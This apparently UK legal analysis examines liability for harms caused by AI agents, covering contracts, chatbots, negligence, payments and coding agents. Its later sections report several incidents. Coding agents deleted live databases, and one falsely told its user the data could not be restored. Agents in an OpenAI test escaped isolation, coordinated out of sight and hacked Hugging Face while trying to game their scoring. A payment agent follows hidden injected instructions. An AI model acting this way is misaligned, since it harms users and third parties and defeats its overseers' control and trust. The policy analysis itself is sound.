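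On that reasoning, the hotel is probably bound by its order for the towels. But B2C2's software followed fixed rules that one man had written, and he could give evidence about what he had in mind. An agent built on a learned model has no such author. The model developer knew nothing about the order, the agent builder wrote general instructions, and the supplier's manager may have typed only "accept all orders in stock". A court could consider what any of them knew, but would usually find that none knew anything relevant. So the more a business automates, the harder it becomes for its customers to prove that it knew of their mistakes.

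English courts may follow *Quoine* but do not have to. Singapore's contract law is close to England's, which adds to the decision's weight. But the dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, was a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have realised on seeing the prices. His approach is better suited to AI agents that learn their behaviour, because it doesn't depend on finding a programmer.

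The Taskforce does not resolve the towel example. Its draft did not cover how contracts are formed, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. Consumers can usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days, which will undo many mistaken purchases, but the hotel is a business and has no such right.

### When a chatbot gives the wrong answer

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case about a false statement by a chatbot. The airline's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot's statement, as it was for the rest of its website, and awarded the customer a few hundred dollars for negligent misrepresentation.

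The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts even in Canada, so *Moffatt* has little formal weight in England, but the result there would probably be the same. The Taskforce also concluded that a business cannot avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

An English customer might even have an easier case. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party whose false statement persuades another to sign a contract must prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. An airline would have difficulty proving this if no employee had seen the statement.

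A false statement can also damage the reputation of someone who has never dealt with the business. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce's final view is that a company publishes an agent's defamatory words if it "participated in, or authorised" the publication. This is more likely if someone at the company reviews the text first, or if the company uses the agent to address the public in the course of business. Unfortunately, a company that checks its agent's work therefore takes on more risk of liability than one that doesn't.

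### Proving that somebody was careless

Most people harmed by an AI agent will have no contract with the company that built it. Suppose a pharmacy uses an agent to answer messages in the evening, with a pharmacist on duty to supervise it. The agent tells a customer to take twice the correct dose of her blood-thinning tablets, and she suffers a serious bleed.

She cannot sue the agent, which has no legal personality and no money, and the pharmacy is not vicariously liable for its software, just as the hosting company was not. The Taskforce agrees on both points. But the pharmacist is a human employee, so the pharmacy is liable if he was careless. He was careless if he saw the agent giving strange answers earlier that evening and carried on reading the newspaper.

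If the pharmacist did nothing wrong, the customer's claim depends on what the companies did. The pharmacy clearly owes her a duty of care. The firm that built the agent for pharmacies probably does too, because a wrong dose is the most obvious way such a product could hurt someone. The developer of the underlying model is less directly involved. Legal IT Insider reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms that arise when others use their models. But a wrong dose may be foreseeable even to them, since people often ask chatbots about medicines.

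Breach is harder to prove. The pharmacy was careless if it let the agent discuss doses without checking them against the customer's prescription. The agent builder was careless if its own tests showed the agent confusing doses and it released the product anyway. But if both tested properly, and the agent answered 200,000 messages correctly before making its first mistake, then perhaps nobody was careless, in which case the customer gets nothing in negligence.

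Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's statement as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The Taskforce also says that the ordinary law of negligence applies, and ordinary negligence requires carelessness. The quoted sentence therefore makes more sense as meaning that a careless developer cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent made its own decision. Read alone, it would seem to make the developer strictly liable to her, even without carelessness, because wrong answers are always foreseeable.

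What counts as careless will also change. The Taskforce warned professionals that they could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have. For example, a pharmacist might have to explain why he did not use software to check his calculations.

The customer would be better off if a hospital had sent the message. Hospitals owe patients a "non-delegable" duty, so they remain responsible for safe treatment even when they hand the work to somebody else. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce concluded that a hospital would probably be liable for harm caused by an AI it used for this work, even if it had been careful in deciding to use it. The court would presumably have to ask whether the agent's advice would have been acceptable from a doctor, much as a car is compared with an imagined driver under the 2024 Act. Employers owe a similar duty to provide a safe system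 of work. It is less certain that a high-street pharmacy owes this kind of duty.

### Proving what caused the harm

The customer can easily prove that the message caused the bleed, because she still has it on her phone. She must also prove that the carelessness she has shown led to the message. If the agent builder skipped a round of testing, she has to show that the tests would probably have revealed this fault. That is hard if even the developer cannot say why the agent gave the answer.

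The Taskforce accepts that opacity makes causation harder to prove but considers the difficulties "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. Courts already decide claims about diseases that doctors only partly understand. The final statement also cites the rule of material contribution from those cases. If several careless parties contributed to one harm, but no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it, the victim may only have to show that a party's breach materially contributed.

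This rule could help a claimant when mistakes by an agent builder, a deployer and a data supplier together caused her harm. It does not help her if she cannot prove that anyone was careless, which is the more likely problem.

A victim's own mistakes can reduce her damages. If the correct dose was printed on the box and the customer noticed the difference, a court might find her partly to blame. The Taskforce's examples include users who ignore an AI system's warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear. Such arguments will be strongest against businesses, which can be expected to supervise their own software.

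Someone else may also have caused the harm deliberately, for example by tricking the agent into giving dangerous advice. The Taskforce considers the developer and the deployer unlikely to be liable in that case, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts must be for them to be liable. The companies behind the most widely used models therefore have the best protection against claims about misuse.

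### Where contracts leave the loss

The hotel whose booking records an agent deleted has a harder claim in negligence than the pharmacy's customer, because most of its loss is purely economic. The hotel never dealt with the agent builder or the model developer, and courts are reluctant to find that such distant suppliers took on responsibility for a stranger's finances, especially when the businesses involved have already divided the risks through a chain of contracts. In practice, the hotel's claim is against the hosting company it pays for its booking system.

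Contracts are the most important framework for liability in an AI supply chain, according to *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026). English law adds a promise of reasonable care and skill to a contract for services, so the hotel has a good claim if the hosting company ran an agent on live records without a safe backup. But the contract may limit how much the hotel can recover. Software suppliers often cap their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous year, and many also exclude lost profits.

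In this example, which uses invented figures, the hotel loses £60,000. It pays the hosting company £150 a month, and the hosting company pays the agent builder £2,000 a month. Each contract limits the supplier's liability to 12 months' fees, which is £1,800 for the hosting company and £24,000 for the agent builder. Both suppliers broke their contracts, and neither contract excludes lost profits. The model developer's terms leave the agent builder with no claim against the developer.

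| Who bears the £60,000 | If both limits hold | If a court rejects the hosting company's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | £58,200 | £0 |
| Hosting company | £0 | £36,000 |
| Agent builder | £1,800 | £24,000 |
| Model developer | £0 | £0 |

A court could reject the limit under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which requires such terms to be reasonable when a business imposes them in its standard contract. Judges consider, among other things, each side's bargaining strength and who could have insured against the loss. A limit of £1,800 looks low for a service that holds all of a hotel's reservations, but the hosting company would argue that nobody can sell the service for £150 a month and also insure the hotel against losing its summer income.

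In the second column, the hosting company, as deployer, owes the hotel for the whole loss but can recover less than half of it from the agent builder. The hosting company may not be able to challenge the builder's limit in the same way, because the 1977 Act will usually not apply if the builder is American and Californian law governs the contract.

Some contracts go further and require the deployer to indemnify the developer, which means reimbursing it for claims that other people bring. If the pharmacy's customer won a claim against the model developer, the developer's contract with the agent builder could not reduce what she received, because she never agreed to it and the 1977 Act bars businesses from excluding liability for injuries that their negligence causes. But an indemnity would let the developer recover the money from the company that gave the indemnity, so the developer would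 have less reason to fix the model.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised this arrangement in September. The committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In the hotel's case that might still be the hosting company, which could have kept a backup that the agent could not reach. The criticism fits the pharmacy's case better, because a pharmacy cannot retrain a model that confuses doses.

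### Is software a product?

Under product liability, the pharmacy's customer might not have to prove carelessness. The defect itself should be easy to show, because nobody expects an agent to double the dose of a dangerous medicine.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 may not apply to the agent. The Act covers products, which lawyers generally take to mean tangible things. According to a guide from Legal 500, this includes software that is part of a tangible thing but excludes services. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that the Taskforce's statement takes a similar view. The customer probably can't sue under the Act because the advice came from a server. If the same software had given her the same wrong advice through a talking pill dispenser in the pharmacy, she probably could have sued the dispenser's manufacturer under the Act.

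Even if software were a product, the developer could raise the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when it supplied the product. It would argue that testing could not have covered every conversation. The customer would reply that everybody in the industry knows that language models sometimes get numbers wrong, and that the defence is for unknown dangers, not for known ones that appear unpredictably. Her argument seems better, because a defence that covered every error missed in testing would excuse almost any failure of a learned system.

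The Law Commission proposes to count software as a product, and this would expressly cover AI systems, including those supplied digitally. The consultation is open until 14 January 2027. Online marketplaces could also be liable, which matters when the producer is abroad or has disappeared. The existing defences would stay, adapted for digital products. A substantial modification by the producer would restart the ten-year limit on claims, so a company that keeps retraining its agent could stay liable for much longer.

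The Commission also proposes compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, which would give a claim to a family that loses its photographs. Unless the final version goes further, the hotel would have no claim for its booking database, because the database is used only for business and even the proposed wider rule on property would require some private use.

Northern Ireland will get broader rules sooner, because it is due to adopt the EU's new product liability directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

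### Does the existing law do enough?

The Taskforce thinks existing law can mostly deal with harm caused by AI. David McIlwaine, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, sees a core theme of its statement as being that AI has not created a "legal vacuum". Judges have adapted negligence law to each new technology by comparing new facts with those of earlier cases, and they can do so again without Parliament defining AI or guessing what it will be doing in five years. Businesses can write contracts that suit their own risks. A special statute would also create disputes about which systems it covered, and someone injured by bad software might have different rights depending on whether the software had learned from examples.

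This argument is strongest where a person has been hurt and somebody was obviously careless. The long wait for reform also gives it some support, since victims need an answer now. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) predicts that disputes will reach the courts long before any comprehensive liability regime exists.

The opposing argument starts with the careful pharmacy and its one bad message in 200,000. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) examines how autonomy, opacity and the number of parties involved can make it hard to hold anyone liable. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes its description of the worst outcome, in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for the harm. The discussion paper also considers giving AI systems legal personality, which would require a way to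 provide them with money.

Other critics are more concerned that claims the law already allows are too hard to win. In *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms*, a news report from March 2026, Ian Jeffery, the chief executive of the Law Society, said it should be easier to prove what caused the harm and who should pay. The think tank IPPR, in *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, argues that British civil procedure thwarts attempts to sue technology companies. The pharmacy's customer might need experts in medicine and machine learning to find out whether she had a case. Someone in Moffatt's position, with a few hundred dollars at stake, could not afford that, and he won only because his case needed no experts.

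The critics have the better argument on compensation. The Taskforce shows convincingly that a judge would always have a rule to apply, but in some of these cases the victim would get no compensation under that rule. Parliament passed the 2018 Act to prevent that outcome for people like the cyclist. Whether AI agents need the same treatment depends partly on how often they cause serious harm even when the companies behind them have been careful, and nobody has good figures on that yet.

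Reform could also go too far, because businesses would have to pay for more generous rules and would pass some of the cost to customers. The Law Commission's terms of reference for the product liability review treat promoting innovation as a consideration, which Freshfields welcomed.

Ministers have committed to very little. The Joint Committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator, but the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The October Budget promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Law Commission's review. That promise is one bullet point in a 166-page document, Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, and it leaves open whether victims could sue.

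## Would the scheme work for agents that handle money?

Banks already do much of what the 2018 Act requires of motor insurers. If a thief empties a customer's account, her bank normally refunds her and then decides whether to pursue anyone. Finance also has licensed firms, managers who answer personally for failures, and rules for software that trades by itself. But most of these rules assume that a person decides to make each payment.

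### What finance already has

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, normally by the end of the business day after it learns of the problem. The customer may have to bear the first £35 if someone used a lost or stolen card. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details.

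That rule does not help someone if a fraudster tricks her into making a transfer herself, because she authorised it. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most of these victims too, up to £85,000 per claim (Frontier Economics, 2026). The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rules for ordinary bank transfers, expected this limit to cover over 99% of claims. The victim's bank should pay within five business days, but it can pause that deadline while it investigates, and it may deduct an excess of up to £100.

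The fraudster's bank then repays half of what the victim's bank paid out, as Linklaters explains. A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was dishonest or grossly negligent. According to Allen & Overy, the bank must prove gross negligence and cannot refuse a vulnerable customer's claim on that ground.

This arrangement closely resembles the 2018 Act but improves on it in one way. A motor insurer must prove a defect or carelessness to recover its money from a manufacturer, whereas the two banks split the cost by a formula.

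Financial regulation also makes individuals answerable. Under the Senior Managers Regime, banks and investment firms assign their main responsibilities to named people. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager responsible for that area if it shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Managers remain answerable when the technology comes from a supplier. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise a supplier properly before a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. But the regime does not cover companies that provide only payment services or electronic money, and many firms that want to offer payment agents may fall into that group.

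Firms that trade by algorithm have the most detailed duties. They must test their software before using it, limit the price and size of its orders, monitor it in real time and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

### A £600 ticket

In a hypothetical case, a traveller tells an AI agent to buy a plane ticket for £600. The agent finds a good imitation of an airline's website and follows hidden instructions on the page to pay a refundable deposit. It transfers £9,000 from her current account to a fraudster, and she receives no ticket.

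The first step of this fraud has already happened. In June 2026 a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT's shopping answers included sites imitating the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI.

Under the refund rule, the result depends on what the traveller had agreed with her bank. If she had registered the agent with the bank, set a £700 limit, and a fault let the £9,000 payment through, the bank owes her a full refund because she never consented to that payment. If she had given the agent general access to her account and mentioned the £600 only to the agent, the bank will argue that the payment followed the agreed procedure, and she will probably lose.

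The bank would then have to treat the payment as authorised, so the reimbursement rule ought to apply. But that rule covers a fraudster who sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software. RUSI concludes that such a payment could fall outside both this rule and the one for unauthorised payments.

She would recover nothing under the 2018 Act, because it excludes pure economic loss. A version for agents that handle money would need a wider definition of damage. Suppose Parliament made the user's bank liable for any loss that an agent caused by making a payment without her approval. The bank would refund the £9,000 and could then claim against whoever was liable to her.

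| Rule | Traveller bears | Her bank bears | Fraudster's bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule, with a £700 limit agreed with the bank | £0 | £9,000 | £0 |
| Refund rule, with no limit agreed | Probably £9,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Reimbursement rule, if deceiving the agent counts | £100 | £4,450 | £4,450 |
| Reimbursement rule, if it does not count | £9,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Rule modelled on the 2018 Act | £0 | £9,000, less anything it recovers | £0 |

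The third row assumes that her bank deducts the full £100 excess.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) could probably close the gap between the existing rules by itself. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 requires only that the payment was "executed subsequent to fraud or dishonesty", according to the PSR's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025). Those words don't require the fraudster to have deceived a human. The government plans to merge the PSR into the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main regulator of financial firms, but the PSR keeps its powers until Parliament acts, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation* (2026).

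### What did she authorise?

Under regulation 67 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. She can consent in advance, so an agent can lawfully pay without asking her each time. She must consent in the form and by the procedure she has agreed with her bank.

That wording suits direct debits but works badly for agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that a customer who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorised any one purchase. It suggests that regulators might divide authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission for the agent to act within specified limits.

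For credit, including credit cards, the 2017 Regulations replace the main refund rules with section 83 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which protects a borrower when "another person", who is not acting as her agent, uses her credit. Software is not a person, so a court would have to decide whether the traveller had used the card herself, through a tool, or whether this was a situation Parliament did not foresee in 1974.

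Fraud is the easier case, because everyone agrees that something went wrong. Suppose instead that the agent buys the traveller a £2,400 business-class seat from the real airline because she said she had to arrive by Friday. The reimbursement rule does not apply, since nobody deceived anyone, and the airline can probably hold her to the contract for the same reasons that bound the hotel to its towel contract. Whether she has suffered a loss depends on whether she wanted the seat, whereas a car that hits a cyclist has plainly caused an accident. A traveller who has changed her mind about the trip also has an incentive to say she did not want the seat.

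A bank would find it hard to settle that argument. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at an American banking conference in November discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A first-payer rule as broad as the 2018 Act's would therefore invite dishonest claims. A safer rule would make the bank refund payments that break a recorded instruction, and leave the user with purchases that fit her instruction but disappoint her.

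The FCA has considered something similar. It asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change consumer finance, and *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommended minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers. These include "structured and verifiable mandates" that record what an agent may do, its limits and how the user can withdraw permission. Mills preferred to develop the standards through Open Finance, an existing programme for sharing customers' financial data, but acknowledged that agents might spread before the standards are ready.

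Technology companies and card networks are building their own versions. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital mandate setting out what the agent may buy. The same month, OpenAI and Stripe launched a system in which a payment token works only for a particular seller and up to a particular amount. Visa and Mastercard have schemes that let sellers recognise registered agents. These tools mainly provide evidence and control. A signed mandate does not in itself oblige anyone to refund the traveller, so a dispute over a card payment still depends on the card network's rules and her legal rights as a consumer. Her signature could even count against her if the mandate was as loose as "book whatever gets me there" and the bank used it as proof of consent.

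British regulators have not yet chosen a rule. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would consider whether payment regulation needs to change for AI agents, according to Payment Expert (2026). In October it announced plans for a framework covering an agent's identity, its delegated authority, accountability and how it carries out transactions, according to *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026).

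### Can the bank pay first?

A bank makes a good first payer for much the same reasons as a motor insurer. It has money, a regulator watches its finances, the customer can find it, and it already handles thousands of similar claims.

But a bank may not even know that software is making the payment, whereas an insurer knows which model of car it is covering. The FCA published expectations for firms on this problem on 24 November. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, firms should find out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and what the customer has consented to. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, given the liabilities.

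Some banks may well refuse to give agents access to accounts. According to Freshfields (2026), extending the 50:50 reimbursement rule to agents could cost banks a significant amount in total, because agents can authorise many payments quickly. Determined customers could still give an agent their password and let it log in as them. They might then lose their refund rights for being careless with their security details, so a policy meant to reduce the bank's risk would leave them worse protected.

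The bank would also struggle to recover its money. Section 5 of the 2018 Act gives an insurer only the claims that the victim already had against others. The traveller's best claim is against the company that sold her the agent, for failing to take reasonable care to protect it from hidden instructions. If that company merely packaged another firm's model, she, and therefore her bank, would probably have no useful claim against the model developer, because negligence law seldom covers lost money and product liability does not cover it.

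Freshfields suggests that banks make contracts to share the risk with agent developers. That will work for a bank's partners, but not for a developer that has no relationship with the bank. Parliament could instead require the company supplying the agent to pay a fixed share of the refund. The fraudster's bank now pays half, which gives it a reason to keep fraudsters from opening accounts. An agent company that paid a third would have a similar reason to stop its product from following hidden text, and nobody would have to prove in court why the agent had done so. A fixed share is cruder than liability based on fault, and it would sometimes make a careful company pay for a bank's mistake.

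Larger businesses would need separate treatment, because the reimbursement rule covers only consumers, charities and the smallest firms. Regulation 63 also lets a bank and a larger business agree to drop several of the refund protections. A company with 50 employees whose agent pays a forged invoice may therefore be able to recover the money only through its contracts. The 2018 Act has no such gap, because a car's insurer must compensate the owner of a damaged warehouse as well as an injured cyclist.

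### Who would be the authorised entity?

If a licensed payment company provides the agent, that company already answers to the regulator. Addleshaw Goddard notes that companies licensed to start payments from customers' bank accounts would remain responsible for their systems' actions, even autonomous ones. The FCA has also warned technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them. For example, an app that explains mortgages may need a licence once it starts arranging them.

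General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. When one takes over a browser and fills in a bank's payment page, it looks to the bank like the customer, and it is debatable whether its maker is providing a payment service. Mills found that about 26% of people trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though few realise that the formal routes to compensation will not apply. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to review the boundary of its powers within three to six months of the July report, but only Parliament can change that boundary.

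The larger difference is that the FCA licenses companies, whereas under the 2024 Act the government will authorise particular vehicles after checking that they can drive safely. No official has to test a payment agent before it spends anyone's money. Mills wants the FCA to assess AI models but advises against certifying them. This is understandable, because a car's driving can be judged against traffic law and the Highway Code, but there is no similar code for choosing a savings account. A narrower test looks feasible, though. An examiner could check whether an agent stays within its limits, stops when told to and ignores instructions hidden in a web page.

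The regulator relies on senior managers instead. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) describes the Mills Review as following criticism from MPs.

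Mills recommended no change to the accountability model, and no firm asked him for one. Under the November expectations, the firm and its managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the AI. According to Albu, firms must show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, including under stress. But a manager who cannot inspect the supplier's model still has to guess how much testing is enough. The 2024 Act's nominated person is a tougher equivalent who can go to prison over false safety information, but her duty concerns what the company tells the regulator, not how well it runs its systems.

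### Protecting the user

The user-in-charge of a self-driving car has immunity from driving offences, but someone whose agent overspends mainly needs protection from the bill, and how they delegated the spending matters. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's consumer guidance describes several approaches to delegation, including approving every transaction and letting the agent act within set limits.

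Requiring the traveller to approve every payment would have the same weakness as the transition demand in a car, because she would soon stop reading the requests if there were 30 a week. Tapping to approve a payment would also make it much harder for her to argue that she had not authorised the £9,000. She might still be better off than if she had delegated the decision, because the fraudster would have deceived a human, and the reimbursement rule would clearly apply unless she had been grossly negligent. A rule that protects inattentive approval better than sensible delegation encourages the wrong choice. In a speech that Burges Salmon quotes, the Bank of England doubts that a human can realistically supervise everything agents do.

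The reimbursement rule also requires customers to pay attention to specific warnings from their bank. If a warning appears while an agent is filling in the form, the agent may dismiss it and carry on without the traveller seeing it. Banks should send such warnings to the customer's phone and hold the payment until she answers. A bank that shows a warning only to software should not be able to blame the customer for ignoring it.

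The 2018 Act offers a reasonable model for limiting a user's protection. A vehicle owner can lose cover for her own injuries if she alters the software in ways her policy prohibits. Likewise, a user who disables an agent's safeguards, or raises its limit to £10,000 to avoid the prompts, could bear some or all of the resulting loss.

### Limits that a bank can enforce

Defined limits of operation probably carry over better than any other part of the vehicle scheme. A car can obey a rule against driving in fog only if it recognises the fog, which it may fail to do. But a bank can block every payment above £700 without understanding the agent. It can also restrict the agent to existing payees, which would have stopped the fraud even if the fraudster had asked for only £600. RUSI similarly distinguishes permission to pay known suppliers at verified bank details from discretion to choose who gets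 the money.

Tight limits make an agent less useful. For example, an agent that can pay only the gas company and the landlord cannot shop around for a flight. A limit on each payment also does little to restrain an agent that makes many small payments, so the bank needs to limit the total as well.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Small transactions can add up fast, as they did at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. The firm had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. When the stock market opened, that server began running code the firm had stopped using years earlier. The code kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades.

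Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. While trying, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those run the old code as well. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of roughly $170,000 a second, and needed a rescue from investors within days. At that rate, a ten-second handover, which may be adequate on a motorway, would have cost Knight about $1.7 million.

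The software was not an AI agent, and a learned system would be even harder to diagnose in 45 minutes. Paying the victim first would have been irrelevant, because the victim was Knight itself and the traders on the other side of its mistakes mostly kept their gains. Knight lacked a check that all eight servers matched, a working limit on its total exposure and a quick way to switch everything off. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before trading began, but nobody had designed them as alerts or acted on them. The American securities regulator fined the company $12 million in 2013 for inadequate controls.

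British trading rules already require safeguards of this kind, and consumer agents could use scaled-down versions. If an agent that normally makes four payments a week suddenly makes 400, the bank should freeze its access automatically and investigate afterwards. The company behind the agent should also be able to suspend it for all customers at once, as the government can suspend a car's authorisation under the 2024 Act. Stopping a payment is usually less dangerous than stopping a car, but a user could still lose a house if the agent is frozen halfway through the purchase.

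### When many agents do the same thing

Vehicle regulators look for a car that drove badly, but financial agents can cause trouble even when each one behaves sensibly. Mills estimates that British savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. An agent that moves its user's savings to a better account is doing what she wants. But if two million agents built on the same model move savings to the same account on the same morning, the banks losing the deposits could struggle to find the cash.

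No rule for compensating victims fits this case well. No single agent caused the harm, each user authorised their own transfer, and the victims may be the banks' other customers or shareholders. A first payer would have no particular person to compensate or to sue. Insurers also find simultaneous losses the hardest to cover.

The annual fleet assessment under the 2024 Act would be too slow for agents that handle money. Mills recommends that the FCA use AI to watch outcomes across firms in near real time, because a change in a widely used model might look like only a slight oddity at each firm. He would have humans decide whether to intervene. That is sensible for decisions about punishing a firm, but Knight's losses suggest that the first pause has to be automatic. Regulators could agree the triggers with banks in advance, such as a limit on how much money agents can move out of one bank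 in an hour, and let people decide when to end the pause.

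## Would it work for agents that write code and run computers?

An agent that works on a computer is harder to confine than one that makes payments, because a command that cleans up a test system can destroy a company's records if the agent runs it in the wrong place. Two incidents are good tests of the vehicle scheme. One agent deleted a customer's database, and a year later hundreds of agents broke into another company.

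### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent, which writes programs from descriptions in plain English. The agent deleted the project's live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

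Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, and Masad promised Lemkin a refund, as NDTV reported.

A similar accident in April 2026 did more damage. In nine seconds, an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. Its customers had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. Almost the same thing happened to the hotel in the invented example.

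### The test that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement, and relied on isolated test environments to contain the agents. Some agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

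Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to get round.

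Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also got into four accounts on other services and, a week later, gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

The dispute is over whether OpenAI was at fault, since nobody contests that the agents were its own. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". In August a coalition of state attorneys general blamed the company's testing and oversight (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and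 Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, California alleges, OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and its staff made the connection the next day.

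California is relying on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the practices in question, but these remedies would not compensate Hugging Face.

### The vehicle scheme applied to both

| Part of the vehicle scheme | Replit | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays the victim first | Probably pays nothing, because the 2018 Act excludes pure economic loss | Probably pays nothing, for the same reason |
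| One company answers for the machine | Replit, which supplied the agent | OpenAI, which trained the models and ran the test |
| The machine may operate only in stated places and conditions | The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent did not follow it | The agents got out of their isolated environments |
| The user is immune | Lemkin would not answer for the deletion | There was no outside user to protect |
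| A regulator can investigate and suspend | It could have confined the agent to test databases | It could have stopped the testing, if the scheme covered tests |

The last entry is difficult because most of the 2024 Act's controls apply to vehicles that the government has authorised, and a prototype has no authorisation to suspend. The Act deals with prototypes mainly through section 53, which makes it an offence to use a car with neither a driver nor a licensed operator. A scheme for AI agents that covered only finished products would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. A scheme that did cover it would have to apply from when a company first runs an agent that could reach other people's systems, including by escaping.

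A version of section 53 for agents would also need that section's defence of reasonable ignorance, and OpenAI would rely on it. California would answer, much as in its lawsuit, that the company had plenty of warning.

### Which company should answer?

Choosing a company was easy in both incidents because a single firm had supplied or run the agents. PocketOS is a better test because four companies were involved. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent, Railway hosted the database, and PocketOS was using the agent. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, emphasised the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he pointed out that a single request to Railway could delete the live data and the backups without confirmation. The agent also had access to credentials with very broad permissions.

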